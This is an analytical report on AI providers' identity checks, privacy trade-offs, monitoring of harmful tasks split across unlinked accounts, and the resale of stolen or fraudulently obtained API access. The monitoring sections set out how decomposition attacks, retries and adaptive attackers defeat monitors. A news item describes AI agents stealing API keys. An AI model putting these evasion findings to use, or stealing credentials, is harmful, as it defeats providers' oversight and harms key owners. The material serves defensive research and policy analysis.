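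Song's figures cover all of Persona's customers, and he offered no data to support them. They are plausible, though, because very few people are on the lists and many share a name with someone who is. Persona's remedy is to compare the flagged person's face with public photos of the person on the list, if the customer chooses this option and the flagged person consents. This may clear people faster, but it requires them to hand over more sensitive data to correct an error they didn't make.

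### Documents in a contractor's hands

A person can change a stolen password but not their face. Techdirt's *Hackers Expose The Massive Surveillance Stack Hiding Inside Your “Age Verification” Check* (2026) argues that mandatory age checks create central stores of biometric data that thieves will inevitably break into. Identity checks on AI customers collect much the same data. In *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, a developer worries that a contractor might be hacked, or go bankrupt and sell the data.

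Discord, a chat platform, had such a breach in 2025. Hackers obtained more than 70,000 government IDs, according to *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software* (Gioino, 2026). Discord blamed 5CA, an outside company it used, and said the breach affected only people who had contacted its customer support or trust and safety teams. Appeals create a similar risk, because a company has to keep a document until staff can review it.

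Some critics say the checks are also illegal. Mike L argues that OpenAI violates a California rule against collecting more personal data than necessary. Another user cites an Oregon law that restricts "swiping" driver's licenses, meaning reading the data encoded in their barcode or magnetic strip. The law lets a company swipe a license to verify the identity of someone who pays by a method other than cash, but the company may not store the data. It isn't clear that photographing a license counts as swiping it, and neither user cites a court ruling against OpenAI.

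Anthropic replies that it collects only the minimum identity data, doesn't train its models on it, and uses it only to confirm who people are. Its contract with Persona is slightly broader, because it also allows Persona to use the data to improve its own fraud prevention.

Outsiders can rarely check such promises. According to an archived help page from Discord's test of Persona in Britain, the contractor would store information for up to seven days. Song later told Gioino that Persona had redacted all of it immediately after processing. Both may be true if seven days was an upper limit, but users couldn't have known how long Persona would keep their information.

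### What the exposed Persona code showed

On February 16, 2026, Celeste and two other security researchers announced that they had found readable source code on a Persona server with a government-related address. The code described 269 possible checks. L33tz reported in *Hackers Expose Age-Verification Software Powering Surveillance Web* that the software compared selfies with watchlist photos, searched for news linking people to crimes such as terrorism, and could retain data for up to three years. Some later coverage went much further, including Blaze Media's *Gamers REVOLT over age-verify scheme subjecting users to 'suspicious entity detection'* (2026), which said that a system piloted by OpenAI was allegedly sending selfies to government agencies.

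The researchers had found source maps, which turn the compressed code that a website sends to browsers back into readable code. In Persona's own account, *Post-incident review*, its director of security, Harris (2026), says an engineer left the maps exposed on a test server that held no customer data. Persona took the server offline 24 minutes after its security team learned of the researchers' post. Harris admits that the company had no clear policy on source maps for test servers.

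| Question | What the researchers found | Persona's answer | What outsiders could confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did user data leak? | 2,456 files of interface code | The server held no customer data | The researchers reported code, not user records |
| Does OpenAI screen its users? | A server named "openai-watchlistdb", running since November 2023 | Yes, by name, birth date and country, against public sanctions and warning lists | The server's name and age, from public certificate records |
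| Does that screening use faces? | Code for comparing selfies with photos of politicians | No, OpenAI's version contains no such code | Nothing about OpenAI's version |
| Does Persona send OpenAI users' data to governments? | Forms for reporting suspicious activity to US and Canadian financial authorities | No, financial institutions file these reports with their own credentials | No evidence of a transfer |
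| How long does OpenAI's data stay there? | References to a three-year maximum | One year | OpenAI publicly states up to a year |

The code shows what Persona's software can do, but not which features OpenAI uses, because every customer's interface comes from the same code. Multiplayer.it also pointed out that the researchers never saw the systems where Persona processes the data. An older case study supports Song's statement that OpenAI began with sanctions screening, but it also comes from Persona. OpenAI did not answer Blaze Media's request for comment, so Persona has been the main source for what happens to OpenAI users' data.

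The critics still have a serious complaint about disclosure. According to Celeste, the screening began about 18 months before OpenAI told the public about any identity verification requirement. By her count, Song answered six of her 18 questions fully, three partly and nine not at all. He left open whether police can obtain data about people who fail a check.

### How much a provider can learn about anyone

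The techniques that expose misuse can reveal just as much about an innocent customer. Anthropic has said it traced accounts used for distillation to specific researchers. A company that can do this could also, in principle, learn which official is sending documents to a journalist or who is writing for a banned opposition group. An identity check makes this easier because it attaches a legal name to every request from the account.

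Some of these people may stop using the service even if nobody ever reads their prompts. A dissident can't be sure who will own the data in five years, or which government will have power over the company that holds it. Businesses have a similar concern about confidential work. A law firm preparing a merger may not want its prompts compared with requests from strangers, possibly including the other side. If a monitor blocks one customer's request because of what others have asked, the refusal may reveal something about those others.

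The same powers can also protect dissidents. In February 2026, OpenAI described a ChatGPT user associated with Chinese law enforcement who asked for help editing status reports on covert influence operations. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reported that the company saw this as evidence of a large, sustained effort to suppress dissent. The public learned about that effort only because OpenAI had read the user's requests.

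A case is harder to judge when the accused organization disputes it and the provider holds most of the evidence. In August 2026, OpenAI tied banned accounts to the Burke Institute, which rejected the suggestion that it was not a legitimate think tank. Fortune (2026) could check part of the story because the institute had a public website. One of the institute's listed authors didn't know it was using her name. Reporters would have little to examine if an ordinary user were accused based on private prompts.

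Providers say they hand user data to governments only under strict conditions. OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026) requires valid legal process that is consistent with international human rights norms, or an emergency involving a risk of death or serious injury. In civil cases, OpenAI (2026) promises to notify users before it discloses anything, where this is legally possible and appropriate. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* covers the second half of 2025, and OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives the number of requests for the following six months:

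| Type of request | Received, July–December 2025 | Led to disclosure | Accounts affected | Received, January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-content, such as names and payment details | 224 | 146 | 307 | 620 |
| Content, such as prompts and answers | 75 | 62 | 84 | 146 |
| Emergency | 10 | 1 | 1 | 28 |

These numbers are tiny for a service with hundreds of millions of users, and OpenAI doesn't disclose data in response to every request. But in six months, non-content requests nearly tripled and content requests almost doubled. The table leaves out US national security requests, which the law lets OpenAI report only as a range, in this case 0 to 249.

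A short retention period helps protect users' privacy, but a government can delay deletion. Anthropic explains that under US law, an agency may ask a provider to preserve an account's data for 90 days while it seeks a legal order. A provider that never stored the prompts has no prompts to preserve, which is one reason some customers want zero data retention.

### Proving "one person, one account" without a name

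A provider that only wants to stop one person from opening a thousand accounts doesn't need to know who that person is. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a digital credential that proves its holder is a real person who has not already used it for another account. The paper's contributors included researchers at OpenAI and Microsoft.

One way to build such a credential has three steps:

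1. **Issue.** An issuer, such as a government office, checks that somebody is a real person and has not received a credential before. The person's phone creates a long random secret, and the issuer signs it without seeing it.
2. **Proof.** When the person signs up for a service, the phone proves that it holds a secret with a valid signature. It uses a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The service sees neither the secret nor the signature.
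3. **Pseudonym.** The phone combines the secret with the service's name to compute a pseudonym, *P* = *H*(secret, service). *H* is a function that always gives the same output for the same input but is practically impossible to reverse. The proof also shows that the phone computed *P* correctly.

Suppose Ana uses her credential at two AI providers. Each gets a different pseudonym, and they can't tell from the pseudonyms that both belong to her, even if they compare records with each other and with the issuer. If she tries to open a second account at the first provider, her phone produces the same pseudonym and the provider refuses the account. The provider can also ban her by blocking that pseudonym, without learning her name. The issuer must not see her secret, because anyone who knew it could compute her pseudonym at every service.

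The credential protects Ana's privacy only at sign-up. Her payment card, internet address and prompts can still identify her and link her accounts at different providers. A personhood credential also doesn't show whether she works for a sanctioned company or is qualified to test a bank's security, so it can't replace the checks for the most restricted models. Many API customers are businesses, and personhood credentials are only for individual people.

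An issuer in such a system can exclude somebody from every service that relies on it by refusing to recognize them, and a corrupt issuer can create credentials for people who don't exist. Accepting several issuers reduces the risk of exclusion but weakens the limit on accounts per person. If a provider accepts five issuers that don't compare their records, one person may be able to open five accounts.

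The holder can also lend or sell the credential. A provider that sees only a pseudonym will find this especially hard to notice, because it has no face or name to compare with the person using the account. Issuers could lock the secret into a phone's hardware or require in-person renewal, but the holder could still hand over the phone.

If Ana loses her phone and the issuer lets her create a new secret, she gets new pseudonyms everywhere, so a banned user could escape a ban by reporting a loss. If the replacement has to produce the old pseudonyms, somebody must keep a copy of the secret or a way to recover it, which thieves and governments could try to obtain. Bans that survive a replacement would also make mistakes worse, since a wrongly banned person could never start again. A provider using such credentials would therefore need a better appeals process.

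World ID, which the company Tools for Humanity runs and launched in the United States in 2025, is the best-known attempt to build a personhood credential. It scans people's irises to stop anyone from enrolling twice. Users don't have to show an AI company their passport, but they must let someone else scan their eyes. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lists personhood credentials among the forms of identification it accepts.

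## Whether monitoring can work when accounts cannot be linked

Reading everybody's prompts is easier to defend if it stops misuse that nothing else would stop. The hardest case is a controller whose accounts share no traces, which leaves only the requests as evidence. Two papers from 2026 reach different conclusions about how much requests alone can reveal, but both can be right because they make different assumptions about what innocent customers ask for. In April, *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported that a monitor with no account information could interrupt most split tasks while refusing very few benign requests. In August, Sun and colleagues, a team that includes two of the same researchers, proved that under some conditions no monitor can do this.

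### A monitor that ignores accounts

TwinGate compares each new request with all earlier ones, whoever sent them. It converts every request into two embeddings. One comes from an ordinary language encoder and reflects the text's literal meaning. The other comes from an encoder trained to place parts of the same malicious task close together, even when their subjects differ. The training also separated harmless requests from malicious ones but did not pull harmless requests toward each other, so harmless requests did not form tight clusters.

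If a new request means nearly the same as an earlier one, TwinGate gives it the same decision. Otherwise, it finds the earlier request whose second embedding is most similar and blocks the new request if the similarity exceeds a threshold. In one test, the first block came on average at request 2.65 of a task, so the attacker had usually received one or two answers by then.

On tasks it had not seen in training, TwinGate blocked at least one part of more than 76 percent of malicious tasks and less than 0.2 percent of benign requests. It doesn't need names or addresses, but it has to keep a numerical record of requests from unidentified users, which customers with zero data retention may not accept.

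The benign requests came from public collections of instructions for chatbots, such as coding questions and general conversation. The team also used the models that split the malicious tasks to split about 250,000 harmless ones, so that TwinGate could not succeed just by recognizing the style of a split task. But the team didn't set out to collect benign requests that needed the same answers as the malicious ones.

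### Identical logs, different harm

Such requests matter because, as in the baking contest, the four questions could come from one person assembling the recipe or from four unrelated bakers. Sun and colleagues build on this ambiguity in a proof that covers every possible monitoring rule.

Suppose that nobody else asks about cakes, and that the prompts, account labels, times and any random numbers the rule uses are the same in both cases. When the first question arrives, the rule receives the same input in both cases, so it makes the same decision. The logs are therefore still identical when the second question arrives, and the same reasoning applies to each later question. If the rule answers all four questions, the recipe leaks in one case but not in the other. If it refuses one, it protects the recipe in the first of these cases but turns away an innocent baker in the other.

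More computation doesn't help, because summaries, embeddings, classifier scores and the model's draft answers all derive from the same requests and so are the same in both cases. A better model may notice sooner that the four questions add up to the contest cake, but it can't tell from them whether one person is collecting the answers. That information has to come from outside the requests, for example from an identity check or a payment record.

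The proof shows that identical logs are possible, but not that they are common. Real attackers may differ from ordinary users in their timing or wording, and a monitor can use any such difference. How well monitoring works therefore depends on how closely attackers resemble benign users who want the same things.

### The cost of protection with one attempt

Sun and colleagues next calculate how many benign users a provider must refuse when nothing distinguishes them from an attacker. They call each piece of functionality that a task needs an operation. A matched request is a benign user's request for one of those operations, such as an innocent baker's question about lemon glaze. If the attacker asks for each operation only once, the lowest attack success rate (ASR) that any rule can achieve is:

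ASR = max(0, 1 − *B*/*D*)

ASR is the chance that the attacker gets every operation needed for the least protected task. *B* is the average number of matched requests that the provider blocks. *D* is the sum, across all tasks, of the number of matched requests for the operation that has the fewest in each task.

Suppose 40 innocent customers ask about butter, 30 about egg whites, 25 about the tin and 20 about the glaze. The provider needs to withhold only one answer to protect the recipe, and refusing the glaze questions affects the fewest customers, so *D* is 20. If the provider is willing to refuse five innocent customers on average, it can refuse every glaze question on a random quarter of occasions. The attacker then succeeds 1 − 5/20 = 75 percent of the time. No rule can do better without refusing more innocent customers on average, because the provider cannot distinguish the attacker's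 question from the 20 innocent ones and must refuse each with the same probability.

The formula assumes, in the provider's favor, that the provider knows exactly which operation each request supplies and has unlimited computing power.

In the team's own data, with 91 tasks and 11,393 matched requests, *D* is 1,998, so stopping every attack would mean blocking 17.54 percent of the matched requests. With a limit of 1 percent, or about 114 requests, even the best rule would leave an ASR of about 94 percent. A provider that aimed to stop only some tasks could stop more of them per false block, because few benign users request certain operations. Blocking 2.23 percent of matched requests would disrupt a quarter of the tasks. Overlap between tasks also reduces the number of blocks needed, since one refusal can disrupt several tasks, but stopping every attack still required blocking 13.41 percent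 of matched requests when the tasks shared 80 percent of their operations.

### Regular customers and newcomers

The provider needs to refuse far fewer benign requests if benign users come back under labels it recognizes. Suppose everyone who needs a certain operation for innocent reasons works at one testing laboratory, which requests it every week from the same account, while the attacker uses a new account. The provider can pick one operation in each task and refuse the first request for it from any account it has not seen before. The laboratory has one request refused and then gets its answers as usual, but the attacker never gets the answer needed to complete the task.

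In the data from Sun and colleagues, this rule stops every attack and wrongly blocks about 0.80 percent of matched requests, one for each of the 91 tasks. If every benign request comes from a new account instead, with its text unchanged, the same rule refuses all 1,998 of them, which is again 17.54 percent of matched requests.

The team also sampled 800 arrangements between these extremes. With 1 percent of matched requests blocked, the median ASR was 80.24 percent, with a 5th percentile of 36 percent and a 95th of 91 percent. A provider that serves mostly long-standing business customers may be nearer the extreme where stopping attacks means blocking few legitimate requests, and one with millions of free sign-ups nearer the extreme where it means blocking many. The rule also disadvantages newcomers, since a legitimate start-up's first request looks just like the attacker's, and it gives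 little protection if attackers can obtain established accounts.

### When people try again

Honest customers often try again after a refusal, and so do attackers. The second formula from Sun and colleagues allows up to *R* attempts at each operation:

ASR = max(0, 1 − *b* / (*d* × (*R* − (*R* − 1) × *b*)))

Here *b* is the share of matched requests the provider blocks, counting repeated attempts separately. A job is one task a benign user wants done, however many attempts it takes. The variable *d* is the smallest share of jobs the provider would have to block completely to stop every attack. With one attempt, the formula reduces to 1 − *b*/*d*, which is the earlier trade-off in shares rather than counts.

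At *d* = 0.0506, which matches the median of the sampled arrangements, and *b* = 1 percent, the attack success rate (ASR) is about 80 percent with one attempt, 90 percent with two and 98.75 percent with sixteen. With 10,000 benign jobs, a 1 percent limit lets the provider turn away 100 users if everyone tries once. If everyone can try sixteen times, turning one user away for good takes sixteen refusals, so the same limit covers only about six users. The provider must then withhold an operation much less often, so more attacks succeed.

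Retries also make monitoring much less effective in the favorable case with the testing laboratory. With 1 percent of requests blocked, the ASR rises from zero with one attempt to 37.09 percent with two and 92.10 percent with sixteen.

Much of this increase depends on how the provider counts false blocks. If it counts users who never get an answer rather than refusals, the formula becomes ASR = max(0, 1 − *f*/*d*), where *f* is the share of benign jobs that it blocks at every attempt, and the number of attempts no longer matters. A provider willing to leave 1 percent of benign users without an answer would again face an ASR of 80 percent. Repeated attempts therefore don't defeat a monitor that makes the same decision every time, but a real monitor has to recognize the operation again at each attempt.

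### Ten policies and 91 tasks

To compare real monitors with these limits, Sun and colleagues built a set of synthetic programming tasks with unauthorized purposes and ran them only in a closed test environment. Two commercial models refused all 491 candidate tasks. The team kept the 262 that an open model without safeguards could not complete alone but could complete with answers to separate, permissible requests. It then selected the 91 tasks in which every operation had at least ten matched requests, for a total of 365 operations.

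Language models wrote the 11,393 matched requests by placing an attacker's technical need in a harmless setting. Automatic tests confirmed that the answer to each one performed the same function as the answer the attacker would need. The team also repeatedly changed which of the matching requests counted as the attacker's, without changing the text, so that a monitor could not succeed by recognizing a particular style.

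A policy was acceptable if it blocked no more than 1 percent of matched requests and no more than 0.5 percent of unrelated requests. The unrelated requests came from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The main test used 21 of the 91 tasks, which the team had kept out of training, and gave the attacker one attempt:

| Policy | Attack success | Matched requests blocked | Unrelated requests blocked |
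|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Classifier based on words and characters | 94.61% | 1.320% | 0 |
| Safety classifier, current request only | 100% | 0 | 0.498% |
| TwinGate | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Clusters across accounts, adapted from Brown and colleagues | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Running summary of related requests | 97.64% | 0.641% | 0.135% |
| Judge with descriptions of the protected tasks | 94.44% | 1.377% | 0 |
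| Judge that reads neutral notes on each request | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Matching to a list of known operations | 93.88% | 1.419% | 0 |
| Perfect knowledge of operations, one shared memory | 0% | 22.34% | 0 |

The running summary was the best realizable policy within both limits, but 97.64 percent of attacks still succeeded against it. It blocked 0.651 percent of the attackers' requests, almost the same rate as for the matched requests. A task needed about four operations, so refusing requests at random at that rate would have disrupted about 2.5 percent of tasks, roughly what the policy achieved.

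The team gave the last policy the exact operation behind every request, which no real provider has. When the policy used one memory for all customers, it stopped every attack but blocked more than a fifth of the matched requests. When it used a separate memory for each recognizable account or group, it blocked nobody, but attackers who used unlinked accounts always succeeded. A reference monitor that had information about who would combine the answers stopped every attack with no false blocks.

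Most of the monitors were good at recognizing what a request was for. Five of the eight methods that a provider could build distinguished requests for the listed operations from unrelated ones with an AUC of about 0.97 to 0.99. They could not distinguish the original attack requests from the matched ones, with AUCs close to the chance level of 0.5. The team got this result only after fixing a flaw in its data. Every matched request had begun with the same 162-character passage, which the original attack requests lacked, and several methods could tell the two apart from that alone.

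Retries raised attack success by more than the formula requires. In a version of the test meant to confirm that it could detect a good defense, attack success on the first attempt was 8.75 percent against the word-based classifier and zero against the policy that matched requests to known operations. Both rates were within the limits, but after one retry both were close to 99 percent.

Attackers can also learn from refusals. In 3,072 simulated settings, a standard learning algorithm that saw only whether the service had allowed or blocked its requests reached 99.4 percent success, compared with a median of 47.2 percent for an attacker who didn't adapt. The provider can't learn from its decisions in the same way, because it never finds out whether a refused request came from an attacker or an honest customer.

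The tasks and benign requests are artificial, which limits how far the percentages apply elsewhere. All the tasks involve programming, the team tested one company's models as they stood in July 2026, and it invented the ways benign users share accounts. Thresholds chosen on one set of tasks also worked poorly on others. On 11 unfamiliar task families, the running summary cut attack success to 2.54 percent but blocked 64.73 percent of the matched requests.

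The selection of tasks also favors the attacker. Every operation had to have at least ten matched requests, but a real harmful task may include a step that hardly any honest user needs. *D* would then be small, and the provider could refuse that step without turning away many honest users. When Sun and colleagues reduced the matched requests to one for each attack request, about 40 percent of attacks succeeded against the running summary after one attempt, and 84 percent after five.

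### Ordinary traffic and look-alike requests

The favorable results come from tests that hide attacks among users who mostly want something else. TwinGate's benign users ask general questions, and Brown and colleagues' cross-account monitor had to find split hacking exercises among ordinary coding and web-browsing sessions. Sun and colleagues instead hide each attack among users who want exactly the same functions as the attacker.

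Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, varied the surrounding traffic within one experiment. They trained a small model to find earlier requests that serve the same hidden purpose as a new one, and tested it on 2,005 parts of split tasks, some harmful and some benign. For each part, the model searched 50,000 WildChat requests mixed with the other parts of the same task. Its top result came from the right task 95.7 percent of the time. This fell to 91.0 percent when the team added the parts of 24 other tasks, and to 77.2 percent when it instead added, for every part, five requests that were similar in meaning but belonged to different tasks.

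Accuracy fell most for harmful tasks. With both additions, the five search models in the comparison ranked the right task first for only 51 to 62 percent of harmful parts, compared with 88 to 96 percent of benign ones. Liao and colleagues conclude that the models in their test failed mainly because requests resembled one another, rather than because of the volume of unrelated traffic.

Monitoring also depends on recognizing harm once the related requests have been found. In another test, a language model judged each request together with five that the search had found, and it recognized 74.1 percent of the harmful requests. When the team gave it five genuine parts of the same task instead, it recognized 76.8 percent, so better linking would have helped that judge very little.

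| Study | Benign requests around the attack | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TwinGate | General instructions and parts of harmless tasks | Over 76% of malicious tasks interrupted, under 0.2% false blocks |
| Brown and colleagues | Ordinary coding and web-browsing sessions | More campaigns caught than by a standard monitor, with a smaller advantage in heavier traffic |
| Liao and colleagues | Real chat requests, then added look-alikes | Right task ranked first for 95.7% of parts, then 77.2% |
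| Sun and colleagues | Requests for the same operations, plus real chat requests | 97.64% of attacks successful under the best policy within the limits |

TwinGate also failed the August test for a more ordinary reason. As released, it read only the first 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each request, while the programming requests typically ran to well over a thousand, so it processed less than 5 percent of the text. After the team corrected this and other problems with the input, TwinGate could distinguish the listed operations from unrelated requests fairly well (AUC 0.78), but it distinguished attack requests from matched ones no better than chance (AUC 0.50). It still had no setting that stopped attacks within the limits. These results are little evidence of how TwinGate would handle the short questions it was built for, but they agree with the other monitors' results on matched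 requests.

How much look-alikes matter to a provider depends partly on how rare they are. In one of the traffic mixes that Sun and colleagues used, they made up 0.061 percent of benign traffic. With that mix, the policy with perfect knowledge and one shared memory would stop every attack that came without retries and block about 155 of every million benign requests. All 155 refusals would fall on the 610 or so requests from people with an innocent need for those functions. Sun and colleagues warn that averaging over all traffic can hide how much harm a monitor does. A provider might still accept these refusals if the affected customers could get their answers another way, for instance through an access tier for verified professionals.

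### Why copying a model is easier to notice

Harmless accounts that resemble a distillation campaign also limit how often a provider can detect one. Khilar considers a group of accounts, such as a company comparing models, whose requests follow the same pattern as the campaign's. If such a group appears in a share π of weeks, and the provider accepts false alarms in at most a share α of weeks, no test can catch the campaign in more than a share α/π of weeks. For example, if false alarms are limited to 1 percent of weeks and a harmless group appears in one week out of ten, a test can catch the campaign in at most 10 percent of weeks.

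A campaign that differs even slightly from ordinary traffic gives the provider more evidence every week. If *G* is the average weekly difference (the relative entropy between weeks with and without a campaign) and α is the accepted probability of a false alarm, the provider needs about ln(1/α)/*G* weeks to detect the campaign with the best test. With α at 1 percent and *G* at 0.5, that is about nine weeks, soon enough to interrupt a long campaign.

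A copier who imitates ordinary traffic also collects fewer useful answers. In Khilar's data, 1.48 percent of ordinary queries fell in the region useful to a copier. A campaign of 1,640 queries a week that looked exactly like ordinary traffic would therefore include about 291 useful queries over twelve weeks. If the provider already knew which accounts to watch, the campaign could add only about 51 more before the best possible test would be likely to detect it. It could add more if the provider didn't know which accounts to watch. This severely limits anyone who needs many thousands of answers, but it doesn't prevent misuse that requires only four.

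### What a provider could measure

None of these studies used a provider's account records. WildChat contains consumer conversations rather than API traffic, and Khilar had to treat each internet address as an account. Liao and colleagues point out that estimating how often people split tasks across sessions would require private production logs.

A provider with such logs could choose a few dangerous tasks, list the steps they need and count how many benign requests involve each step. Automatic classifiers seem good enough to find candidates, although staff would have to check a sample because real matches are rare. If every dangerous task has at least one step that honest users hardly ever request, monitoring looks much more promising than the August results suggest. If every step is common, the provider faces something close to the limit that Sun and colleagues derived.

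The provider can then check who sends those requests. For the least common operation in each task, it can calculate from old logs, without refusing anybody, what share of all matched requests came from accounts asking for that operation for the first time. A rule against newcomers would refuse that share of requests. A share near 0.80 percent would make the rule attractive, while one near 17.54 percent would probably be too high. The logs would also show how many customers try again after a refusal, and whether the monitor makes the same decision when they do.

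For distillation, the provider could measure how often legitimate groups act together as a campaign would. Khilar has published a script for this. Coordination among ordinary users doubled between two periods of the same chat log, so the provider would need to measure it more than once.

A provider could test the monitor most directly on campaigns it has already confirmed through other evidence, such as shared payment cards. It could hide the account links, replay the requests among real traffic from the same weeks, and count how many campaigns the monitor catches and how many matched benign requests it blocks. The test would probably overstate the monitor's performance, because controllers who carelessly share a card across accounts may also be careless with their prompts.

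## What one more account costs: stolen keys, resold access and borrowed identities

A controller whose accounts share no traces is hard to catch, but still has to obtain each account. If a replacement costs a dollar, a ban does little to deter the controller, and a thousand accounts cost only $1,000. Verification and bans therefore work only to the extent that they make accounts expensive. The price depends on a market in which some people sell stolen access, others register accounts in bulk to collect free credits, and others supply the documents and faces that identity checks require.

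### Who sells access, and at what price

Many people who buy resold access don't intend to misuse it. Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* describes professors, students, tech workers and hobbyists who want Claude, which Anthropic doesn't offer in China. They buy from resellers that Chinese developers call transfer stations, which forward requests through servers abroad and accept payment in yuan. Elsewhere, people buy from resellers because it is cheap or because they don't want to give a provider their name.

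Qian found that almost nobody runs the whole business. Suppliers sell accounts, phone numbers or payment cards. Resellers pool the accounts and handle customers, and smaller sellers buy access wholesale and repackage it. If a provider closes a reseller's accounts, the suppliers and customers remain, and a replacement can be running within hours. AI News' *Anthropic Claude faces industrial scale AI model distillation* quotes Anthropic on the same problem: "when one account is banned, a new one takes its place". One network in that case ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

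Many resellers are small. *Free tokens for sale*, published in August 2026 by Okta, which sells login software, examined one that had left its status page public. The page showed 881 users, 872 of them active. A second service had nearly 970 users, according to The Hacker News. Okta thinks Chinese-language resellers are more numerous and operate on a larger scale.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 resellers whose services appeared in 187 academic papers. Individuals who disclosed no verifiable identity ran 15 of them, and four of the 17 had closed by the time the team finished writing.

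Advertised prices vary widely. Matt Lenhard's investigation of the market, which Willison (2026) summarized in July, found one of the lowest. According to an excerpt on the link blog skybrian, a package worth $3,333 in official Anthropic credit sold for 425 yuan, or about $60. The buyer therefore paid roughly 0.13 yuan, or 2 cents, for each dollar of credit. The article's own conversion, $0.13 of usage per dollar spent, can't be right. The security company Pillar Security found a smaller discount, 40 to 60 percent, at a marketplace selling stolen access, according to Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks*. Google's researchers found an unlimited plan for about $60 a month when a comparable legitimate subscription cost $100 to $250, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026).

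| Reported by | What sellers offered | Share of the official price |
|---|---|---|
| Lenhard | A package of Anthropic credit | About 2% |
| Okta | Claude models, priced by the token | 5–15% |
| Qian | Claude models, priced by the token | Usually 10–30% |
| Google | An unlimited monthly plan | 24–60% |
| Pillar Security | Models from more than 30 providers | 40–60% |

These are asking prices for different products, so they don't show what a typical buyer pays. Judging by these prices, though, the sellers are unlikely to be paying full price for what they resell.

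### Stolen keys

A stolen API key costs a thief almost nothing to use, because the bill goes to its owner. The thief also benefits from any standing the owner has built up with the provider, such as high usage limits or a completed identity check.

The cloud security company Sysdig named this kind of theft "LLMjacking" in May 2024, when it described attackers using stolen cloud credentials to reach several companies' models. It estimated that a victim could lose more than $46,000 a day. That October, Krebs on Security (2024) reported that people were using stolen AWS credentials to run sexualized chat services, whose customers were therefore using models on other companies' accounts. Some of these services involved role-play about child sexual exploitation.

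Microsoft sued such a group and in February 2025 named four people, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, whom it accused of belonging to the network, which it calls Storm-2139. According to Microsoft, the network used customers' leaked credentials to get into AI services, including Microsoft's own, and resold access with weakened safeguards. Some members built the software and others supplied it to users, who made prohibited images, including sexual images of celebrities.

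The losses have since grown. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) draws on incidents that its Mandiant division investigated at financial, retail, technology and transport companies. According to Help Net Security, some victims ran up more than $100,000 in charges in a day, and some bills reached $1 million before the attackers lost access. One thief made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, which cost the victim nearly $1 million, or just under $2 a call. That thief was supplying the reseller with the $60 plan, which Google believes can be profitable only with stolen keys. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, Google expects criminals to prefer LLMjacking to cryptojacking, which uses hijacked computers to mine cryptocurrency.

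Stolen keys are in good supply. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) analyzed data that malware had collected from 5,871 computers in 162 countries and that someone had released on Telegram. The data contained dozens of valid API keys and thousands of valid session tokens for major technology and AI companies. A session token keeps a user logged in, so someone with a copy may never face a login check.

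In November 2026, Amazon reported an operation that largely paid for itself. For about a month, AI agents stole keys from poorly protected applications and added the working ones to a shared pool, according to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*. The pooled keys covered the cost of the model the agents used to find more. Amazon warned that the attackers had not necessarily broken into every target in the agents' records.

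Stolen access is cheap but unreliable. The reseller with the $60 plan announced several outages, probably because victims had found the theft and revoked their keys. Outages matter little to someone who needs a few answers, but anyone running a long campaign needs a steady supply of replacement keys.

### Free credits and mass sign-ups

The service with 881 users had a different source, telling customers that it pooled accounts with free credit from AWS. AWS offered new customers $100 to spend on AI and other services, and another $100 for completing certain activities. Okta thinks these accounts were probably fraudulent.

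The resale price limits what such a seller can pay for an account. At 5 to 15 percent of the official price, $100 of credit sells for $5 to $15, so the seller makes money if registering the account costs less than that, counting the accounts that fail. Anthropic's $5 credit for new API accounts, which Qian also lists as a target, would bring in 25 to 75 cents.

Start-up credits are worth far more. Google offers AI start-ups up to $350,000, and Anthropic offers successful applicants $25,000 to $100,000. A second reseller claimed to be using such credits. Resold at 10 percent of the official price, a $100,000 grant would bring in $10,000, enough to pay for a registered company, a convincing website and somebody to pass an identity check. A verified identity that cost $100 would therefore make reselling $100 credits unprofitable but hardly affect a business based on start-up grants.

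Some sellers never intend to pay for the access they resell. Hackaday's *Cheap AI Token Resellers* (2026), summarizing Lenhard, describes people who use a service on credit and abandon the bill, or pay by card and then reverse the charge. Others route their customers' requests through a company's badly protected support chatbot, so the company pays. Each account or chatbot may bring in little before somebody notices, but automation lets sellers repeat the fraud many times.

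Some cheap accounts involve no fraud against the provider's billing. Qian mentions resellers who split one $200 monthly subscription among several people, because heavy use costs much less on a flat-rate plan than through the API. If the reseller also had to buy a $100 identity, the first month would cost $300 instead of $200, which is $10 more per person if ten customers shared the account.

Free trials attract automated sign-up attempts in large numbers. Okta recorded more than 105,000 automated attempts to register with one AI video company from 251 internet addresses, about 418 per address. Okta dates them to June 2023 through July 2026, while Kirk, a director with Okta's threat intelligence team, puts them in a single month of 2026. The longer period implies about 90 attempts a day, and the single month about 3,500. Neither source reports how many attempts succeeded, so the figures show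 how easy it is to try to register but not what a working account costs.

Advertised account prices can be just as misleading. One seller on a criminal forum offered an account with the video company for $40 and claimed that it would turn into a paid membership after the trial. The seller was lying and had a record of cheating customers. If half of such sellers cheat, a buyer pays an average of $80 for each working account.

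### Borrowed and forged identities

When a provider requires a passport and a live selfie, sellers can forge both or find a real person to take the check. Qian reports that AI can now produce fake documents and moving faces good enough to fool some verification systems. Amazon's investigation found a separate campaign that used live deepfakes against cryptocurrency exchanges' identity checks, although the report doesn't establish how many of these attempts succeeded.

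The labor-intensive alternative is to pay people to complete the checks. According to Qian, relying on informal conversations and desk research, agents travel to lower-income countries in Africa and Latin America to recruit residents. She gives no price for this. Her closest figure is for the iris scans required by Worldcoin (now World ID), which sellers in Cambodia and Kenya supplied for under $30. A passport check exposes people to more risk than an iris scan and may cost more, so $30 is only a rough guide.

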